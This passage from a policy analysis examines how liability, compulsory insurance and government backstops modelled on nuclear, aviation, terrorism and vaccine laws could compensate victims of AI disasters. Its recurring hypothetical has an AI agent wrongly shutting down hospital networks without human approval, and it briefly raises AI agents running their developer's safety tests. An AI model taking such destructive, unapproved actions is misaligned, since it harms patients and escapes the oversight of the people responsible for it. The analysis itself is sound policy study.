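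A nuclear accident happens in one place, so officials can measure the radiation, draw a circle on a map and send the lawsuits to the nearest federal court. The Three Mile Island settlement used distance from the plant to define who qualified for its main fund. The hospital shutdown, by contrast, would affect four states, and the developer's servers might be in a fifth. Congress could easily name a court in advance, but it would have more trouble defining the event. Lawyers could argue for years over whether a wave of hospital failures was one accident or many, and whether the AI model caused it or merely made it worse. *Unbounded Harms* expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance purposes, and CSIS wants the law to specify beforehand the definition, the size threshold and which official decides.

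One criticism of the nuclear comparison is that nuclear weapons involve central control, physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, none of which apply to AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) replies that the useful comparison is with power plants, not weapons. This avoids the misleading parallel with an arms race, but power plants also have central control, physical limits and accidents that start at a particular moment, so the same criticism applies. The comparison is weakest for open-weight models, which their developers can't withdraw.

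Criminal misuse makes the comparison with nuclear power harder still. Price-Anderson does cover accidents caused by theft or sabotage, which shows that Congress can make an industry pay for other people's crimes. But a saboteur has to get past guards to reach a reactor, while an AI developer offers its model to millions of people it doesn't know. Deliberate misuse would probably be one of the main sources of claims, and an insurer would have to judge how well the model resists it, as well as whether the model works properly. The insurer might also want to exclude state-sponsored attacks, because the nuclear system excludes acts of war. The compulsory insurance could then fail to cover victims of a foreign government's AI-assisted attack.

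### Would one accident hurt every developer?

After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies realized that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Within a year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety lessons among its members. Trout (2024) recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute reported them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

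Trout and colleagues think AI developers have a similar interest in one another's behavior, since an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. The break-ins of 2026 offer some support for this, because several developers had to explain themselves and Congress responded with proposals that would apply to all of them. A shared insurance layer would also give developers a direct financial reason to ask what the others were releasing. If five developers split the industry's share of a $5 billion disaster, each would owe $900 million, compared with $47 million per reactor in the nuclear system.

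However, most nuclear utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so a utility in Ohio could explain its mistakes to one in Georgia without losing customers. AI developers sell similar products to the same buyers, and a detailed account of a failure could reveal how a model works. A developer might profit overall from a rival's disaster, even after paying $900 million for it, if enough of the rival's customers switched to its own model.

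## How government has shared losses in aviation, spaceflight, terrorism and vaccines

Congress has passed laws to share or limit the losses of several industries besides nuclear power, including airlines, rocket companies, commercial insurers, vaccine makers and sellers of security equipment. Some of these laws pay victims, while others only make it harder for them to sue.

### Limits on suits against airlines and aircraft makers

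In 1929 most airlines were small companies that one crash could bankrupt. The Warsaw Convention, a treaty signed that year, capped an airline's liability for a passenger's death or injury on an international flight at 125,000 gold francs, later worth about $8,300. In return, passengers no longer had to prove carelessness. The airline paid up to the limit unless it could show it had taken all necessary precautions, and the limit did not apply if the airline was guilty of willful misconduct. Governments already licensed pilots and aircraft, so the treaty could leave most safety questions to them.

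The limit soon looked too low. In 1965 the United States gave notice that it would leave the treaty, but it stayed after airlines serving the country agreed to pay up to $75,000 and to give up the defense that they had been careful. The Montreal Convention of 1999 replaced the single limit with a threshold, now 151,880 "special drawing rights" (an international reserve unit), or a little over $200,000. An airline must pay a passenger's proven losses up to the threshold even if it did nothing wrong. It must also pay any proven losses above that amount unless it proves that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame.

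An AI law could copy this structure. Each of the 60 hospital families would collect about $200,000 without proving fault, and the developer could avoid paying more only by proving that it had been careful. But the treaties protect passengers, who have a contract with the airline, whereas the patients are more like people on the ground who are hit by a crashing plane.

About half of American states once made aircraft owners pay for injuries and damage on the ground even when nobody had been careless, a rule known as strict liability. By 2002 only six still did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001* (2002). States dropped the rule as flying became safer and more common, so strict liability for AI might also be temporary.

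Small aircraft last for decades, and their makers objected that they could be sued over planes they had sold 40 years earlier. American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1993. They blamed lawsuits, though a weak economy and a large stock of used planes also hurt sales. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against the makers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was 18 years old. Federal regulators already had to approve each design. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, started again after the act passed. The act did not set up a compensation fund, so people hurt in older planes had to rely on the pilot's or owner's insurance, or their own.

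An 18-year limit would mean little for AI, because companies replace their models within a year or two. The ARCH Act's five-year period of liability for published models is the closest equivalent. The exceptions in the 1994 act are more useful. A manufacturer that knowingly hid a relevant danger from regulators gets no protection, and people who were not aboard the plane can still sue. Lawmakers could likewise limit claims by an AI company's customers but not those by third parties such as the hospital families.

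### Government insurance against war and hijacking

Airlines need insurance to operate, but the legal minimum is low. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a survey for people who work on AI governance, puts it at $20 million per aircraft for harm to people and property on the ground. Ordinary aviation policies also exclude war and terrorism, so airlines buy separate cover for those risks. Congress first let the government sell such cover in 1951 so civilian planes could keep flying in wartime.

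After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers gave airlines a week's notice that they were canceling war-risk cover for harm on the ground. They then offered to sell back only $50 million of cover, too little for many airports and aircraft lessors, and the government covered losses above that amount. When the emergency cover was about to expire in March 2002, officials extended it by two months while they studied what private insurers could provide, Insurance Journal (2002) reported. Congress later added cover for the planes, passengers and crew. The U.S. Code's *Insurance* chapter capped an airline's total premium at twice what it had been paying the government for ground cover alone, so the price had little to do with the risk.

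The program lasted more than 13 years, until the general authority lapsed in December 2014 under the U.S. Code's *Ending effective date* provision. Congress created a smaller version in 2022, set out in the Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. If an insurer cancels an airline's war-risk policy, the secretary of transportation may insure the airline for up to 90 days at the old policy's rate.

The 90-day policy would be simple to adapt to AI. Insurers might stop covering hospitals and AI companies within days of the first large loss, and temporary cover would give those customers time to find a replacement. The government wouldn't have to estimate the risk, because it would charge what the private insurer had charged. This works only where private cover already existed, so it would help more with ordinary business policies than with catastrophe cover that nobody yet sells on a large scale.

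### The law Congress passed eleven days after September 11

New insurance could not cover losses that had already happened. On September 22, 2001, President Bush signed a law meant partly to "preserve the continued viability" of air transportation. It limited each airline's liability for the September 11 crashes to the insurance it carried. Congress soon gave the same protection to aircraft makers, airports, security companies and those with a property interest in the World Trade Center. For attacks over the following months, the secretary of transportation could cap an airline's liability to people on the ground at $100 million, and the government would pay the rest.

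The same law created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund. Injured people and the families of the dead could either apply to the fund or sue, though applicants could still sue anyone who had knowingly taken part in the plot. Applicants didn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. A special master, the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, set each award according to lost earnings and suffering, then subtracted life insurance, pensions and similar payments. Feinberg had 120 days to decide a claim, and no court could review the decision.

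Suing was riskier for the families of September 11 victims. Courts often infer carelessness from a plane crash itself because the airline controlled the plane. On September 11 the hijackers were in control, so families had to show some other failure by the airline, such as letting the hijackers aboard. The Congressional Research Service also warned of a "race to the courthouse", since early winners could use up an airline's insurance before others got a judgment.

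Feinberg, Biros and colleagues (2004) report in *Final Report of the Special Master* that 97% of the families of those killed chose the fund. The fund paid $7.049 billion to the survivors of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured. Families received an average of more than $2 million, and injured people nearly $400,000. Feinberg and colleagues attribute the high participation to the uncertainty and delay of lawsuits and to the help the fund gave applicants. Staff told families roughly what to expect and held 3,962 hearings, and more than 1,000 lawyers represented families for free.

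The people who sued waited longer. By 2009 a mediator, Sheila Birnbaum, had helped settle 92 of 95 cases for $500 million, or about $5.4 million each. That is more than twice the fund's average for a death, but the fund had subtracted insurance payments, and families with larger losses may have been more likely to sue. Birnbaum thought the families of those killed "probably" did better by suing but said it was impossible to be sure, according to NYU Law's *9/11 mediator Sheila Birnbaum '65 settles 92 of 95 cases*. The last case settled in 2011. Judge Alvin Hellerstein, who oversaw the suits, said they had involved "great risk", the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported.

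The fund had weaknesses too. A banker's family usually received more than a firefighter's, because awards reflected income. Feinberg later said equal payments might have caused less controversy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sept. 11 Victims Fund Is Declared an Overall Success* (2004). The fund also closed before many rescue and cleanup workers became ill. Congress reopened it in 2011, and by January 2024 it had awarded another $12.6 billion to nearly 56,000 people. *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* (Szymendera, 2024) states that people can file claims until October 2090. A fund for an AI-assisted epidemic would have the same difficulty with illnesses that appear years later.

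The fund, which taxpayers paid for, was only part of the compensation for September 11. RAND's *Compensating the Victims of 9/11* traced $38.1 billion in payments to people and businesses. Insurers paid $19.6 billion, government programs $15.8 billion and charities $2.7 billion. Much of the $38.1 billion went to businesses, which the fund did not cover. A similar fund would pay the 60 hospital families but not the clinics and laboratories that lost income.

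Public money is harder to justify when the company caused the disaster. The airlines were victims of an attack, whereas the hospital developer might have released an agent that its own engineers distrusted. The 2001 law partly addressed this problem by letting the government, after paying a victim, sue anyone the victim could have sued, although it could collect no more from an airline than the airline's insurance. An AI law could keep the quick payments and drop that limit. The government would then pay the families within months and spend years trying to recover the money from the developer.

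### Three layers of cover for rocket launches

Congress set up its system for sharing losses from rocket launches before any disaster, and before the government had licensed a private launch. A 1984 law put private launches under federal licensing and safety rules but left the company liable for all damage to third parties. In hearings in 1987 and 1988, executives said they had to "bet the company" on each launch, while foreign rivals' governments accepted that risk for them. The Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, which licenses launches, recounts this history in *Liability Risk-Sharing Regime for U.S. Commercial Space Transportation* (2002). The government had another reason to require insurance. Two treaties can make the United States liable to other countries for damage from American launches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry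 Regulations* (2025).

The 1988 system, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 51—National and Commercial Space Programs*, divides third-party losses from a launch into three layers:

- The launch company must have insurance or other funds to cover the "maximum probable loss". The FAA sets the amount for each license. It can't exceed $500 million, or the most that insurers will sell at a reasonable cost if that is less.
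- Above that amount, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. Congress must first approve the money, and the government does not cover a company's willful misconduct.
- The company is liable for anything beyond the federal layer.

Alicia Cackley of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, told a House panel that the average insurance requirement was about $82 million (Cackley 2014, *Commercial Space Launches*). If a rocket insured for that amount fell on a town and did $6 billion of damage, the insurer would pay $82 million, Congress could approve about $4 billion, and the company would owe the remaining $1.9 billion. If the company went bankrupt, the victims would lose most of that $1.9 billion, and they could lose much more if Congress refused to pay.

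How much risk the government takes depends on the FAA's estimate of the maximum probable loss, which tries to include any event with more than a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. Cackley reported that the FAA had valued each casualty at $3 million since 1988, estimated property damage by adding 50% to the cost of casualties, and modeled one accident rather than thousands of possible ones. One expert told the GAO that nobody had developed better models because the government had promised to cover the largest losses. A later GAO review found that the FAA had improved its method but had not reconsidered the probability threshold.

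When Cackley testified, no launch accident anywhere had caused losses large enough to reach a government's layer of cover. Insurers were willing to provide about $500 million per launch, far more than the FAA usually required, according to the GAO. Yet Congress has extended the federal layer ten times after first approving it for only five years. It now covers licenses for which companies apply by September 30, 2028, according to the U.S. Code's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*. Temporary help for a young industry can therefore continue after the industry has matured, even when private insurers could take on more of the risk.

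The most useful feature of the spaceflight system for AI is an insurance requirement that depends on the activity. A regulator could require more cover for an agent with access to hospital networks than for one that edits photographs. But this would need a licensing system like the FAA's, and nobody can calculate what a frontier model might do once in ten million times. Launch companies and their customers must also promise not to sue one another. Similar promises among the developer, the contractor and the contractor's hospital customers would leave more of the insurance for the families.

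The 1988 debate is also relevant to Trout's plan for an insurer owned by AI developers. The Reagan administration had proposed an insurance pool instead of federal payments. Critics replied that pooling would not work for an industry with so few companies and only 20 to 30 launches a year open to international competition. Frontier AI also has few companies, although they have far more revenue than the rocket companies of 1988.

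### The federal backstop for terrorism insurance

Insurers also reacted to September 11 by excluding terrorism from commercial property and casualty policies. Lenders would not finance large buildings without that cover, so construction projects stalled, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). In November 2002, Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and committed the government to sharing the largest losses. Congress meant the program to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built up their own capacity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*.

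Federal money becomes available only if the treasury secretary certifies an event as an act of terrorism. It must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, cause damage in the United States, and be part of an effort to coerce the public or influence the government. Insured losses must exceed $5 million for certification, and $200 million across the industry before the government pays anything. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned from the covered kinds of insurance in the previous year. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. If L is an insurer's loss and P its premiums, the federal payment is

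0.8 × (L − 0.2P).

An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in terrorism losses would pay the first $200 million. The government would pay $400 million of the remaining $500 million, and the insurer would pay $100 million. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay for losses above that amount. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. After an attack, the Treasury can recover money through a surcharge on commercial policies, and it must do so when losses are smaller.

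The federal terrorism insurance program will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it. The House passed a seven-year extension by 373 votes to 15 (Recamara 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). The Senate passed its own bill on September 28, 2026, without a recorded vote (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The bills differ on some thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). In early October, the Senate bill was awaiting further action (LegiList 2026, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*). On December 8, Representative Maxine Waters was still urging the House to support an extension (House Financial Services Committee Democrats 2026, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Floor Statement in Support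 of Bipartisan Bill*).

Lawmakers have shown little interest in making insurers bear more of the losses from terrorism. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* describes an amendment that would have cut the federal share to 70% and ordered a study of an annual fee for insurers. A House committee rejected it 49 to 2.

The program's definition of terrorism fits physical attacks much better than cyberattacks. According to Hermann's summary of a 2025 GAO report, a cyberattack might not count as violent or dangerous, its political purpose might be unclear, and the location of its damage might be hard to establish. The hospital shutdown would not meet the definition because nobody intended it. If a gang had directed the agent to demand a ransom, the attack probably wouldn't meet it either, because the gang would have wanted money rather than political influence.

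A terrorist attack that used AI to spread a disease might meet the program's definition of terrorism, but the program would still not cover many of the losses. It pays insurers rather than victims, and it leaves out life and health insurance. Its most promising feature for AI is that insurers must offer cover and bear a large deductible, which keeps their own money at stake. An AI version could also charge the compulsory fees that Trout proposes, which the terrorism program does not have.

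### Vaccine injuries and approved security equipment

By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven most of its makers out of the American market. Fearing shortages, Congress created a no-fault program for vaccine injuries in 1986. Regulators already had to approve every vaccine. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the program, which has awarded more than $5 billion. Injured people must apply to the program before suing the manufacturer. They can still sue afterward, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the law bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

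The program has an official table of injuries. If a listed injury appears within a stated time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For the hospital families, an AI law could similarly presume that a patient who died while the ward monitors were off died because of the shutdown. But the table required decades of medical evidence, and lawmakers could not write one for a kind of AI disaster that has never happened.

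The tax would be easier to copy. A 0.5% levy on $100 billion of annual AI sales would raise $500 million a year. That might pay for a medium-sized accident, but raising the trillion dollars that a pandemic could cost would take 2,000 years.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology, such as baggage scanners, who worried after September 11 that one missed bomb could ruin them. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* describes its two levels of protection. If the Department of Homeland Security "designates" a product, the seller's liability after a terrorist attack can't exceed the amount of insurance the department required. If the department also "certifies" the product, the seller can use a defense borrowed from military contracting that may eliminate its liability and leave victims with nothing from the seller.

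Courts have hardly tested the SAFETY Act. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts invoked the act because its security contractor was certified under it. MGM settled with the victims before any court decided whether the act applied.

Under the SAFETY Act, the Department of Homeland Security examines a product before granting any protection from liability. That review is the feature worth copying for AI. Illinois's SB 3444, by contrast, would have protected developers who had merely published their own safety documents. Examiners can test a baggage scanner against a list of known explosives, but they have no equivalent list for a general-purpose model. A SAFETY Act for AI would therefore make more sense for narrow products, such as a program that screens orders for dangerous DNA.

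### Bargaining before a disaster and after one

The timing of these laws affected what the public got in return.

| Law | When Congress or governments acted | Who pays | Safety regulation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Convention (1929) | While airlines were new | Airlines, up to a limit | Basic licensing |
| War-risk insurance (1951) | Before the 2001 attacks; expanded afterward | The government, in return for premiums | Yes |
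| Vaccine program (1986) | After a wave of lawsuits | Vaccine buyers, through a tax | Yes |
| Space launch amendments (1988) | Before any licensed launch | Company, then perhaps government, then company | Yes, since 1984 |
| Small-aircraft act (1994) | After years of lawsuits | Pilots, owners and victims, for older planes | Yes |
| September 11 law (2001) | Eleven days after the attacks | Airlines' insurers and taxpayers | Yes |
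| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (2002) | Fourteen months after the attacks | Insurers and taxpayers, then perhaps policyholders | No general duty to protect buildings from terrorists |
| SAFETY Act (2002) | Fourteen months after the attacks | Sellers' insurers, or nobody | A review of each product, created by the act |

Rocket companies wanted protection before they would invest, so in 1988 Congress could require insurance in return. In September 2001 the airlines were close to collapse and the economy needed them, so Congress gave them protection for attacks that had already happened and did not make them contribute to the victims' fund. Lawmakers approved the fund without knowing its cost. The Congressional Research Service cites a newspaper report from the day the president signed the law, in which insurance experts said claims could reach $18 billion, more than twice what the original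 fund paid.

An AI developer might be in a similar position after a disaster if thousands of hospitals and banks could not operate without its model. Congress could then limit its liability retroactively to keep it in business. The government could instead press the developer to pay more than the law requires. After an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig caused a huge oil spill in 2010, BP agreed under pressure from the White House to set aside $20 billion for claims, although federal law limited its liability for some kinds of damage to $75 million. But BP was rich and widely blamed, and a developer that was poor, or that the economy depended on, would be harder to pressure.

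There have been few detailed proposals to copy these laws for AI. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* suggests requiring developers of large models to insure against catastrophes and offers the aviation, launch and SAFETY Act rules as possible models, without choosing among them. Trout's layered plan resembles the launch system but adds an industry mutual. CSIS has asked for a law naming the official who decides whether an AI catastrophe has occurred, which resembles certification under the terrorism program. The published texts of the main AI bills in Congress contain neither a victims' fund nor a federal backstop.

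A federal program for cyberattacks might cover some AI disasters sooner. Hermann reports that the GAO suggested keeping any such program separate from terrorism insurance, with clearer payment criteria and with security requirements or incentives for covered businesses. If the criteria did not depend on an attacker's motives, the program could cover the hospital shutdown. Congress has not adopted the idea, and a seven-year extension of the terrorism program would postpone the next deadline for reconsidering it to the end of 2034.

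## Whether victims could prove their case and be paid

People who would rely on existing law expect that victims of an AI disaster could win in court. Supporters of strict liability and compulsory insurance doubt this, and also doubt that victims who won could collect enough money. In the hospital case, the families would have to prove who was responsible for the shutdown and then find someone able to pay.

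### Finding the model and the records

The families may not know which company's model ran the agent. A contractor can send easy tasks to one developer's model and hard ones to another's, or switch suppliers in an update. The contractor's logs and the developers' billing records would usually show which model was used. But if a criminal had used a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, its developer would have no record of this, and the only evidence might be on the criminal's computer.

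Courts have sometimes helped victims who could not tell which defendant had hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly toward a third, and the California Supreme Court made each of them prove that his shot had not caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a drug had harmed the children of women who took it, and the same court let those children collect from each maker according to its market share. The hunters' rule would help victims of an AI disaster only if every developer they sued had been careless. The drug rule depended on all the makers selling the same formula, whereas AI models differ in their behavior and safeguards.

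Once the families sue, they can demand documents from the other side, which is called discovery. But in federal court they must first describe a plausible claim, often without the records that would support it. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that developers disclose so little about their testing and governance that it is hard to hold them liable for harm. Judges can order extensive disclosure, however. In a copyright case brought by news organizations, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations despite its objections about users' privacy.

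The records must still exist, though. AI companies often delete business customers' prompts and outputs within weeks, and a hospital may ask a supplier to keep none to protect patients' privacy. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida involving the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system, Tesla said it could not find important data from the car, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from a chip. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla partly liable. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) describes this as the first time an American jury had held a carmaker liable for an Autopilot crash. The hospital families would have no chip to examine, because the model would run on the developer's servers.

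### What a careful developer would have done

A jury deciding a negligence case needs some idea of what reasonable care required. Haykel, who writes about everyday harms from AI agents rather than catastrophes, considers the lack of clear development standards a major barrier to negligence claims. If every developer tests its agents differently, each can call its own method reasonable.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a shipping case, limits that defense. Tugboats without working radio receivers missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Most tugs had no such radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could save. Under this reasoning a whole industry can be careless, so the families could make the same argument about a human approval step even if no other developer used one.

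Voluntary standards can also help a jury. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that courts could already give weight to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal standards agency NIST. But a general guide leaves much to interpretation. It may advise a developer to manage the risk of unauthorized actions without specifying how many simulated networks to use in testing or how many failures are too many.

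If the developer added an approval step the day after the disaster, federal evidence rules would generally stop the families from using that change to prove carelessness. Courts want companies to fix dangers without fear that the repair will count against them. The families could still use the change as evidence if the developer claimed that an approval step was impossible.

Haykel suggests that legislatures shift part of the burden of proof to the developer. If plaintiffs showed that they were injured because an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practices, the court would presume the developer liable. The developer could avoid liability by proving that it had followed the applicable standards or, if there were none, that it had maintained reasonable safeguards. Plaintiffs would not have to explain how the model worked internally. They would still need a published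 method to compare the agent's behavior with, so the presumption would help them less with new kinds of failure than with familiar ones.

### Whether better care would have prevented the harm

In most cases, plaintiffs must also show that reasonable care would more likely than not have prevented their injury. If *a* is the chance of the disaster without a precaution and *b* is the chance with it, the precaution would have prevented a disaster that did occur with probability

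(a − b) ÷ a.

Suppose more testing would have reduced the yearly chance of the shutdown from 5% to 1%. There is then an 80% probability that testing would have prevented the actual shutdown, so the families should win on this point. If testing would have reduced the chance only to 3%, the probability is 40%, and they should recover nothing. But at $5 billion per shutdown, that smaller reduction would still have been worth $100 million a year.

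This rule is hard on victims when safety depends on several imperfect layers. A precaution that stops 20% of disasters will never meet the test alone, but five such precautions, if independent, would stop about 67%. So the families' lawyers would want the jury to consider all the missing precautions together.

After an AI accident, experts can sometimes run the same model again, which is much easier than restaging a car crash. They could give it the same false alarm a thousand times with the approval step and a thousand times without it, then compare the results. But they would need the original version of the model, its instructions and a realistic copy of the hospitals' networks, and the developer may have changed or retired the model. The court would also have to accept the experts' method as reliable.

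### When a criminal or another company shares the blame

A developer's argument that a criminal broke the chain of causation is weakest when the risk of that crime is what made the developer's conduct careless. In 2003, Judge Alvin Hellerstein used similar reasoning when he refused to dismiss claims against airlines and Boeing over the September 11 hijackings. *Catastrophic Liability* makes the same point using the example of nuclear power, where operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm caused by third parties.

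Victims could also cite developers' own warnings. Anthropic told investors in its stock prospectus that criminals had already used AI to find vulnerabilities and write malware, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company could still argue that it had taken reasonable precautions, or that the attacker would have succeeded without its model. The second argument may be strongest after a biological attack by an experienced scientist who could have found the same instructions elsewhere.

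Even a victim who wins may not be paid in full if the jury assigns part of the fault to someone who can't pay. A jury considering the 1993 World Trade Center bombing assigned 68% of the fault to the Port Authority, which owned the building, and 32% to the terrorists. New York's highest court later threw out the verdict because the authority had governmental immunity. Some states can require a defendant that is partly at fault to pay the whole award, but many others limit each defendant to its own share. The *Benavides* jury put Tesla's share at 33%, so the company owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In a state that limits defendants to their own shares, if a jury assigned 70% of the fault for a hospital attack to an unknown gang, the families might collect only 30% of their losses.

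A plaintiff's own mistakes can also reduce or eliminate an award. The patients did nothing wrong, but a hospital suing over its losses might have failed to keep paper records. Haykel counts four states and the District of Columbia where a plaintiff who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. In another 33 states, a plaintiff recovers nothing once its share of the fault reaches or exceeds half, depending on the state. Two equally careless hospitals in different states could therefore recover very different amounts after the same shutdown.

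### The obstacles that strict liability removes

Under the ARCH Act's version of strict liability, the families would not have to prove what a careful developer should have done, but they would still need evidence about the model and its effects.

| What is in dispute | Under negligence | Under the ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which model was involved | The victim must prove it | The victim must prove it |
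| Access to company records | Needed to prove carelessness and causation | Needed mainly to prove causation |
| What reasonable care required | The victim must prove it | Irrelevant |
| Whether better care would have prevented the harm | The victim must prove it | Irrelevant, but the victim must prove that the model caused the harm |
| A criminal's part in the harm | The developer can argue that the crime was unforeseeable | The developer can argue that its own part was too remote |

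This would remove most of the difficulty in the hospital shutdown, since the logs would show that the agent sent the commands. It would help less with a biological attack, where the main dispute might be whether the model contributed anything important. Ordinary product liability would help less in both cases, because the families would have to prove a defect.

### Safety records as evidence

A jury could use published safety frameworks to check whether a developer broke its own promises and to compare it with other developers. Haykel thinks this kind of transparency could help courts decide what reasonable care requires. If four large developers required human approval before an agent could shut down a network and the fifth did not, the families could cite the four developers' rule as evidence that the precaution was practical. An incident report could show when the developer learned of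 a problem, which would help the families if the developer then kept the agent running for another month.

Required reports may also be harder to withhold than voluntary ones. After a security failure, companies often hire lawyers to direct the investigation, then argue that the findings are confidential because they were prepared for litigation. In a 2020 case over a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the company to hand over such a report because it would have commissioned a similar one even without the prospect of litigation. The court's reasoning should apply more strongly to a report that a statute requires.

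These records have limits as evidence. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, so families would probably have to request the reports in a lawsuit. Developers can redact their published frameworks, and a summary may leave out the failed test that matters most. If an audit found that a developer had followed a weak plan, the developer would want to show the jury that audit in its defense.

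The records may also become harder to interpret. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research. Anthropic also expects that it may become less able to measure how well its models follow human intentions. If AI agents ran the safety tests and summarized the results, the families might find few employees able to explain under oath why the developer had trusted the results.

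### When the damages exceed the company

A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Whether it can pay depends on the size of the loss as well as the size of the company. A developer able to pay $12 billion could cover the hospital families' $300 million in claims forty times over, but less than a third of a $40 billion disaster.

The victims usually can't collect the rest from the company's shareholders. Under the rule of limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but don't owe the corporation's debts. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi hit a pedestrian. The taxi's owner had divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with one or two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that the corporation's lack of money was not enough reason to make the owner pay. Courts do make exceptions when owners treat a company's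 money as their own or use the company to commit fraud.

Corporate structure could therefore matter as much as wealth. Victims can try to collect from all the assets of a corporation that both trains AI models and runs a profitable search business or rocket company, but if it trains the models through a separate subsidiary, they may be able to reach only the subsidiary's assets. SpaceX, which has an AI division, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. That money would help victims of its AI only if the company that owned it was also liable.

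A company facing more claims than it can pay may file for bankruptcy, which pauses most lawsuits and puts one court in charge of dividing its assets. Lenders with a claim on particular property, such as data-center equipment, usually get paid from that property first. Disaster victims generally share what is left with other creditors. Suppose $12 billion remains, and victims claim $40 billion while suppliers claim $20 billion over broken contracts. If the court divides the money in proportion to the claims, the victims receive $8 billion.

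The California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, after its equipment started several wildfires and left it facing an estimated $30 billion in liability. It was still operating and had millions of customers. Its bankruptcy plan set up a trust for fire victims, nominally worth $13.5 billion, with half of that in PG&E stock. The trust has paid most victims about 70% of their approved losses, and many waited years for the money. California law made utilities pay for much of the property damage whether or not they had been careless, so victims' compensation depended mainly on how much PG&E could pay. An AI company might find it harder to fund such a trust with stock, because customers can switch to another model more easily than to another electricity network.

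### What the largest developers could pay

The leading developers have very different finances. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic already had larger cash reserves than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Williams (2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In November, it received about $91.6 billion from its public stock offering and $26 billion from a private sale to other companies, before costs (Anthropic 2026).

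Anthropic could probably pay for a $40 billion disaster today. But Nolan also reports that it has committed to about $895.4 billion in spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its quarterly revenue was $17 billion, and it had an operating loss of $567 million. After a disaster, customers might leave and lenders might withdraw credit while its suppliers still expected payment. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has also promised some business partners unlimited compensation for certain losses. Those partners could compete with disaster victims for the same money.

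OpenAI has less room for an unexpected bill. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expected to use up $45 billion in cash during 2026. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts its annualized revenue at $50 billion and its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. An earlier article, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), had put the loss at $10.9 billion. By December, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Investors might rescue the company after a disaster, so it might still be able to pay, but that depends heavily on their confidence.

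### Insurers' exclusions and new AI policies

Many businesses have had some "silent" insurance for AI, meaning that their ordinary policies neither mentioned nor excluded it. The law firm Fenwick explains that a cyber policy might pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology company's professional policy might cover a software error. Insurers have been narrowing this cover since 2025, when the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans.

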